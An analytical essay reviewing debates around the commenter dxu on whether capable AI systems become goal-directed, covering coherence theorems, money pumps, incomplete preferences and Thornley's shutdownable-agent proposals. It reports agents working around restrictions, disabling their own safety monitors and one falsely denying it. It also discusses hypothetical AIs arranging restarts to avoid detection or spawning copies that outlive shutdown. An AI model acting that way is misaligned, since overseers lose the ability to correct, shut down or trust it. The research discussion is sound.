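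dxu thought that good research depends on choosing the right hypothesis and working out what a surprising result means, and that both draw on the same abilities as pursuing goals in general. Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who was more optimistic about using AI for safety research, replied that almost all research combines existing ideas. A model that can search the whole literature cheaply might make up for poor judgement by trying many combinations, at least where a quick test shows which ones work.

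Later in 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. dxu wrote that this shift in training "basically obviates" safety arguments that relied on models imitating people, because developers were now rewarding models for being right as well as for resembling people.

The commenter Mark Xu thought this was too strong. He argued that a model that starts by imitating people already has ways of thinking that people can follow, and reinforcement learning will reward it for combining them well, though it may also reward ways of thinking that people can't follow. A model trained by reinforcement learning alone has no incentive to use human ways of thinking, so Xu expected the two kinds of model to turn out very different. Cirstea said that it depended on how much reinforcement learning changes a model's inner workings, and that in the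 past this later stage of training had been very bad at changing them. Someone added that if this was still true, developers might be able to freeze most of the model before the later training, which would make the model easier to study.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) dispute six arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. dxu could accept their conclusion, because the 2024 comment says that developers no longer rely on imitation alone. A proof that imitation is safe would therefore cover only part of how developers now build models.

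### Evidence from long-running agents

Models have since become much better at long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures this with a 50% *time horizon*. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). The length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months on METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's updated set of tests from January, already had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do.

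By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress was still exponential on some tasks whose answers a computer can check, the kind where reinforcement learning works best, but models were weaker on work that required judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

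Time horizons are an imperfect test of dxu's argument. Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Human working time also doesn't measure how many ways a task can branch. Typing up a thousand invoices takes days but hardly branches. Still, it is now much harder to attribute a model's lack of wants to an inability to do long tasks.

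OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and that disproved a well-known geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When earlier models ran into a restriction, they stopped and went back to the user. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way around the restriction. This behavior is very close to what Soares meant by wanting, and Soares and dxu would have expected it in a model built for long tasks. I think it is the best evidence for this part of dxu's case.

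It is weaker evidence that the model had goals of its own. OpenAI describes the unwanted actions as steps the model took without permission "in pursuit of the user's goal". Part of the problem was simply that its models got worse at remembering their instructions over a long session. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the whole series of steps, since together they can do harm even when each one looks acceptable.

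In October 2026 OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to leave the safeguards in place and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely denied weakening them. OpenAI said that this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish the job, but that it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

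Over-eagerness would fit the first half of dxu's argument, about persistence, but it wouldn't support the fear that the agents want something their users don't. The false denial is more worrying, although a model can also misreport its work by mistake. One way to find out more, based on Christiano's test, is to give the agents many unrelated jobs and see when they weaken the monitoring. If they do it only when somebody could stretch the instructions to allow it, they are probably reading instructions too broadly. If they also do it when nothing in the instructions suggests it, they may be carrying an aim of their own from one job to the next.

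## Coherence, instrumental convergence and attempts to avoid them

A rule from training, such as accepting shutdown, will sometimes conflict with the result an AI is working towards. dxu and Soares expect a capable system to drop such rules or find ways round them. An agent with inconsistent preferences wastes things it wants, so an agent that can correct its own mistakes has a reason to make its preferences more consistent. If instrumental convergence is right, an exception like "but always let people switch you off" makes almost any consistent goal harder to achieve, and the agent could avoid that difficulty by getting rid of the exception.

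The argument fails if an agent can keep the exception while remaining consistent and competent. Several of dxu's longest exchanges are about whether this is possible.

### What a money pump proves

The drinker who will pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea is vulnerable to a *money pump*, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together leave it worse off. If each swap costs $1, the drinker pays a trader $3 per cycle. A drinker who starts with tea and $100 will have tea and $1 after 33 cycles.

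Results that people call *coherence theorems* go further. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it gave each outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the gamble with the highest average utility. One condition, transitivity, rules out circular preferences. Another, *completeness*, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

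*There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people misread these results, none of which shows that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will choose options that are worse by its own standards.

An agent with circular preferences could also avoid a money pump without changing them, by choosing a whole plan in advance and refusing any plan that goes round the circle more than once. dxu asked whether such an agent would behave any differently from one that had changed its preferences. Jeremy Gillen, who had raised the idea, agreed that for circular preferences it probably wouldn't, though he thought the answer might be different for another of the four conditions.

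Rohin Shah objects that coherence theorems alone don't imply goal-directed behaviour. A robot that spins on the spot all day perfectly maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to any history in which it spins and 0 to every other history. Nobody can money-pump it, and it has no use for money or power. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued against Shah that the theorems still push towards goal-directed behaviour. Both could be right, because the theorems permit harmless agents like the robot, while the push would act on agents that already care about outcomes and keep getting worse ones than they could.

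In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell try to identify when coherence is a non-trivial property. Their agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. For example, an agent might always stay where it is in a building with ten rooms, each connected to every other by a door. If it wanted to finish in the kitchen, it would walk there from any of the other nine rooms. Because it never moves, its behaviour is optimal only if it values all ten rooms equally. Saying that an agent maximizes some utility function therefore constrains its behaviour when the function covers only distant results, but not when the function can also reward the agent's movements along the way. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the theorem leaves out uncertainty. It also doesn't show that training will produce an agent that cares about distant results.

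### Whether a rule can be a simple goal

In a comment on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, keith_wynroe accepted the theorem but thought people used it to treat two claims as interchangeable. The comment called it "very unobjectionable" that one can represent a system as a utility maximizer, but "un-argued for" that the system will resemble a frightening one. The first claim holds for nearly any system, because one can look at the system's effects on some distant region and invent a code in which those effects have the shortest description. Measured in that code, the system is a powerful long-range optimizer.

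This matters because training tends to favour simple solutions. If "never lie" is as simple a goal as "maximize profit", an agent could hold it as one of its consistent preferences, and coherence would give it no reason to drop the rule.

dxu replied with a theorem about description length. Let K₁(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x in one universal programming language, meaning a language that can express any computation, and let K₂(x) be the same for another. Then

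|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c,

where c depends on the two languages but not on x. To see why, write a program in the first language that translates from the second. Anything short in the second language is then short in the first too, apart from the length of the translator. The same works the other way round, and c is the length of the longer translator.

Suppose the translators are 1,000 bits long. If one goal takes 500 bits in one language and another takes 1,200, the second could be the shorter of the two in the other language. But a goal that takes a million bits can't become short, because it still needs at least 999,000. dxu argued that a rule like those of deontological ethics, restated as a goal about the whole history of the universe, would very likely need about 2^(10^80) bits. A language that made this goal short would need a translator about that long, so no physical machine could use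 the language. dxu concluded that nearly all physically possible minds agree about which goals are simple.

keith_wynroe's objection was that c is only an upper limit and can be huge. Even a modest c leaves plenty of room. If a learner halves a goal's probability for each extra bit, a difference of 100 bits changes that probability by a factor of about 10^30. keith_wynroe also doubted the enormous figure, suggesting that some existing physical system would already look like a garbled optimizer of world history, and that specifying it wouldn't take anything like that many bits.

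The theorem is correct, but dxu's figure seems far too large for a simple rule. "Histories in which the agent never lies" is hardly longer than "never lie". Even a goal about the final state of the universe could be described briefly, as running the laws of physics backwards from that state and checking for lies. This would take an enormous amount of computing, but description length doesn't include computing time. If dxu instead measured simplicity by what a real mind can compute, rules might look very complicated as goals about the far future, but the theorem wouldn't establish that because it ignores computing time.

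The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a more practical way to settle the matter, which was to say that systems are scary when they act on preferences about the distant future, and then discuss whether people are likely to build such systems. A preference for never using one's little finger is technically equivalent to some preference about the speeds of air molecules on 1 January 2050, but Byrnes thought this was mostly an irrelevant technicality.

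### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley would give up completeness. He proposes an agent that has ordinary preferences between outcomes in which shutdown comes at the same time, and no preference between outcomes in which it comes at different times. He hopes that such an agent will work hard and have no reason to use any resources to hasten or delay its own shutdown.

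Having no preference isn't the same as being indifferent. *Why Not Subagents?*, also by Wentworth and Lorell, gives the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant being indifferent, all three pizzas would have equal utility, and the person couldn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell argued that incomplete preferences make agents wasteful. Suppose you can't rank a job abroad against your job at home, whether the home job pays $50,000 or $49,000. You could leave the home job at $50,000, go abroad, then return to it at $49,000. You would lose $1,000 without ever acting against a preference.

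Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule that prevents the waste. An agent following it compares all the plans open to it and rejects any that ends in something worse than another plan would have given it. It never follows a plan that leads to the $49,000 job, because it could have stayed on $50,000. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The gaps in its preferences stay open unless it meets options it had never considered, and even then only a limited number can ever close.

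dxu hadn't studied the formal details, and compared what followed to trying an obvious test on code one hasn't read. An agent must choose A or B. If it chooses B, it may then trade B for A+, which it prefers to A. It can't rank B against either of them.

| Plan | Ends with | Does Petersen's rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | A | No, because A+ was available and is better |
| Choose B and keep it | B | Yes |
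| Choose B, then trade | A+ | Yes |

Both of the allowed plans begin with B. dxu said that an agent that foresees this and doesn't pick B has given up a sure gain, whatever the formal definitions say. But picking B is worrying if the shutdown button has been pressed in B and not in A or A+, because the agent may then arrange its own shutdown in order to gain from it. dxu had earlier imagined an AI that sets itself up to restart when conditions are better, then goes inactive to avoid detection.

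Petersen replied that the rule permits the agent to end with either A+ or B and requires neither, so the agent has no reason to make one more likely than the other. dxu asked whether the first choice was still forced. Petersen had confirmed to another commenter that the rule excludes plan A, which implies that it was. The agent rejects A because A+ is better, without ranking A against B. This defends the claim that the gap survives, but it is less help to someone watching the button, who still sees the agent reliably choose the path on which the button gets pressed.

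Wentworth made a similar complaint in the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. For shutdown, he cared much more about what the agent does than about which other plans it would have accepted. An agent might choose arbitrarily between a plan with a shutdown and a plan without one, then defend its choice against anyone who tried to change it. Petersen agreed that permitting several outcomes isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to address this. dxu's test therefore shows that gaps alone aren't enough, but it doesn't refute the full proposal.

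### Thornley's further conditions

One of those conditions was *timestep dominance*. If one plan does at least as well as another no matter when shutdown comes, and better for at least one shutdown time, the agent must prefer the first. The invented numbers below show how this protects the shutdown button.

| Plan | Output if shutdown comes on day 1 | Output if it comes on day 2 | Chance that it comes on day 2 |
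|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as normal | 3 | 10 | 50% |
| Pay to block the button | 2 | 9 | 90% |
| Build a machine first | 0 | 20 | 50% |

Carrying on produces 6.5 units on average and blocking the button produces 8.3, so an ordinary maximizer with only those two options would block it. But blocking gives less output on either day, and its average is higher only because it makes the later day more likely. Timestep dominance therefore requires the agent to carry on.

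dxu worried that the condition would also forbid investment. Building the machine looks bad if shutdown comes on day 1, and a person who refused every plan that would look bad if they died halfway through would never get to the shops. Thornley corrected this. The machine is worse on day 1 and better on day 2, so neither plan dominates and the condition doesn't apply. He also told dxu that there must be many such cases in which people would want the agent to prefer one plan, that this would take additional principles, and that he didn't yet know what they were.

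Thornley's later paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), fills much of that gap. He starts from agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He proves that, with some other conditions, such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. In the table, this means crossing out the last column. If the agent gives the two days equal weight, for example, carrying on scores 6.5, blocking the button 5.5 and building the machine 10. It will build the machine, and it won't give up output to block the button. On this arithmetic alone, though, it would still choose a plan that raised its output on both days and disabled the button as a side effect.

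In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues propose a way to train these preferences. They discount an agent's reward when it repeats a run length, so that it learns to choose between lengths at random and to pursue its goal well whatever the length. This brings back dxu's original problem, because the proof only covers agents that have the right preferences. Somebody still has to show that an agent trained this way will keep those preferences in situations unlike its training.

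Shutdown can also fail without any single agent resisting it. One example, from a thread dxu took part in, is AutoGPT, which has a language model work through a task in many separate steps. One part of such a system might start a copy to finish its own piece of the work, and the copy would keep running after the main system stopped.

### Plans picked at random

The case for instrumental convergence that dxu defended is about plans rather than agents. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked people to imagine picking a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely to be picked. They know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a human brain on a computer at high speed. Bensinger claimed that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. As with the ranked plans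 for curing cancer, the danger comes from the resources that effective plans use. A plan that also protects everything people care about has to be longer, so it is less likely to be picked.

In the argument with jacob_cannell about whether AI systems think like people, dxu defended Bensinger's wording about picking plans at random. dxu said that weighting the plans by length is a *simplicity prior*, a starting assumption that simpler things are more likely. This prior is strong, because if each extra bit halves a plan's chances, a safeguard that takes 20 bits to write makes the plan about a million times less likely.

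Cannell accepted this reading but said that trained systems don't sample plans that way. Training favours simplicity in the model of the world and of action that generates the plans, while the plans themselves can be any length. The shortest set of instructions for producing hot food might well set the kitchen on fire, but a cook who learned from a thousand family recipes will write a long recipe full of precautions, because precautions are part of what the cook learned.

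Cannell's reply is a convincing argument against using Bensinger's claim to predict how language models will behave. The claim assumes we know nothing about a plan except that it works, but we also know where a trained model's plans come from. The claim is still a useful warning about a system that developers reward only for success. The more such a system relies on searching for whatever works rather than on what it learned from people, the more its plans will resemble the ones Bensinger describes.

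### Whether a deep theory needs predictions

In late 2021 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, pressed Yudkowsky on why anyone should trust expected utility theory as a guide to future AI. Ngo argued that if the theory was as deep as Yudkowsky thought, people should have used it to make correct predictions in advance, and he wanted to see examples.

dxu answered with thermodynamics. A beginner can imagine a universe just like ours in which energy isn't conserved. Someone who knows Noether's theorem, which derives conserved quantities from symmetries in the laws of physics, can't, because changing one means changing the other. The second law likewise follows from the universe having begun in a highly ordered state, with no such condition on its end. dxu thought a person who understands this should be nearly certain of the laws without asking for a record of successful forecasts. To change dxu's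 mind, a critic would have to find a flaw in the derivation or show that physics lacks the properties it starts from. With AI, too, critics would have to say where the theory breaks down, with "no shortcuts".

Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. He argued that if people must accept a theory until somebody finds its exact flaw, they will also have to believe deep theories linking AI to capitalism, symbolic logic and ethics. He said he was defending "epistemic rigour", which would be valuable even to someone who was the only person in the world.

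When dxu asked what a nontrivial prediction would look like, a commenter offered one about bacteria. Bacteria need several resources, such as energy and the building blocks of proteins, and many can convert one resource into another and back. If the theory applies to them, they shouldn't run both conversions at once in a loop that burns energy and leaves them where they started, which would be the chemical equivalent of a money pump. The commenter knew of no experiments on this and so counted it as a prediction in advance.

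The thermodynamics analogy supports Ngo's position more than dxu's. Noether's theorem says that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time, and physicists had to find out by observation whether that condition holds. It doesn't hold for the expanding universe as a whole, where light loses energy as it travels without transferring it to anything else. The coherence theorems are also conditional, so Ngo could accept the mathematics and still ask for evidence that training produces agents that meet the conditions.

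dxu's demand that critics name the point of failure is reasonable too, and Thornley and Petersen met it when they picked out completeness and built an alternative. Ngo's demand is harder to meet for a theory about machines that don't exist yet, but the bacteria show that weaker systems can provide tests. Language models could provide another. Researchers could offer models of different ability the same long series of trades, and see whether the more capable ones lose less.
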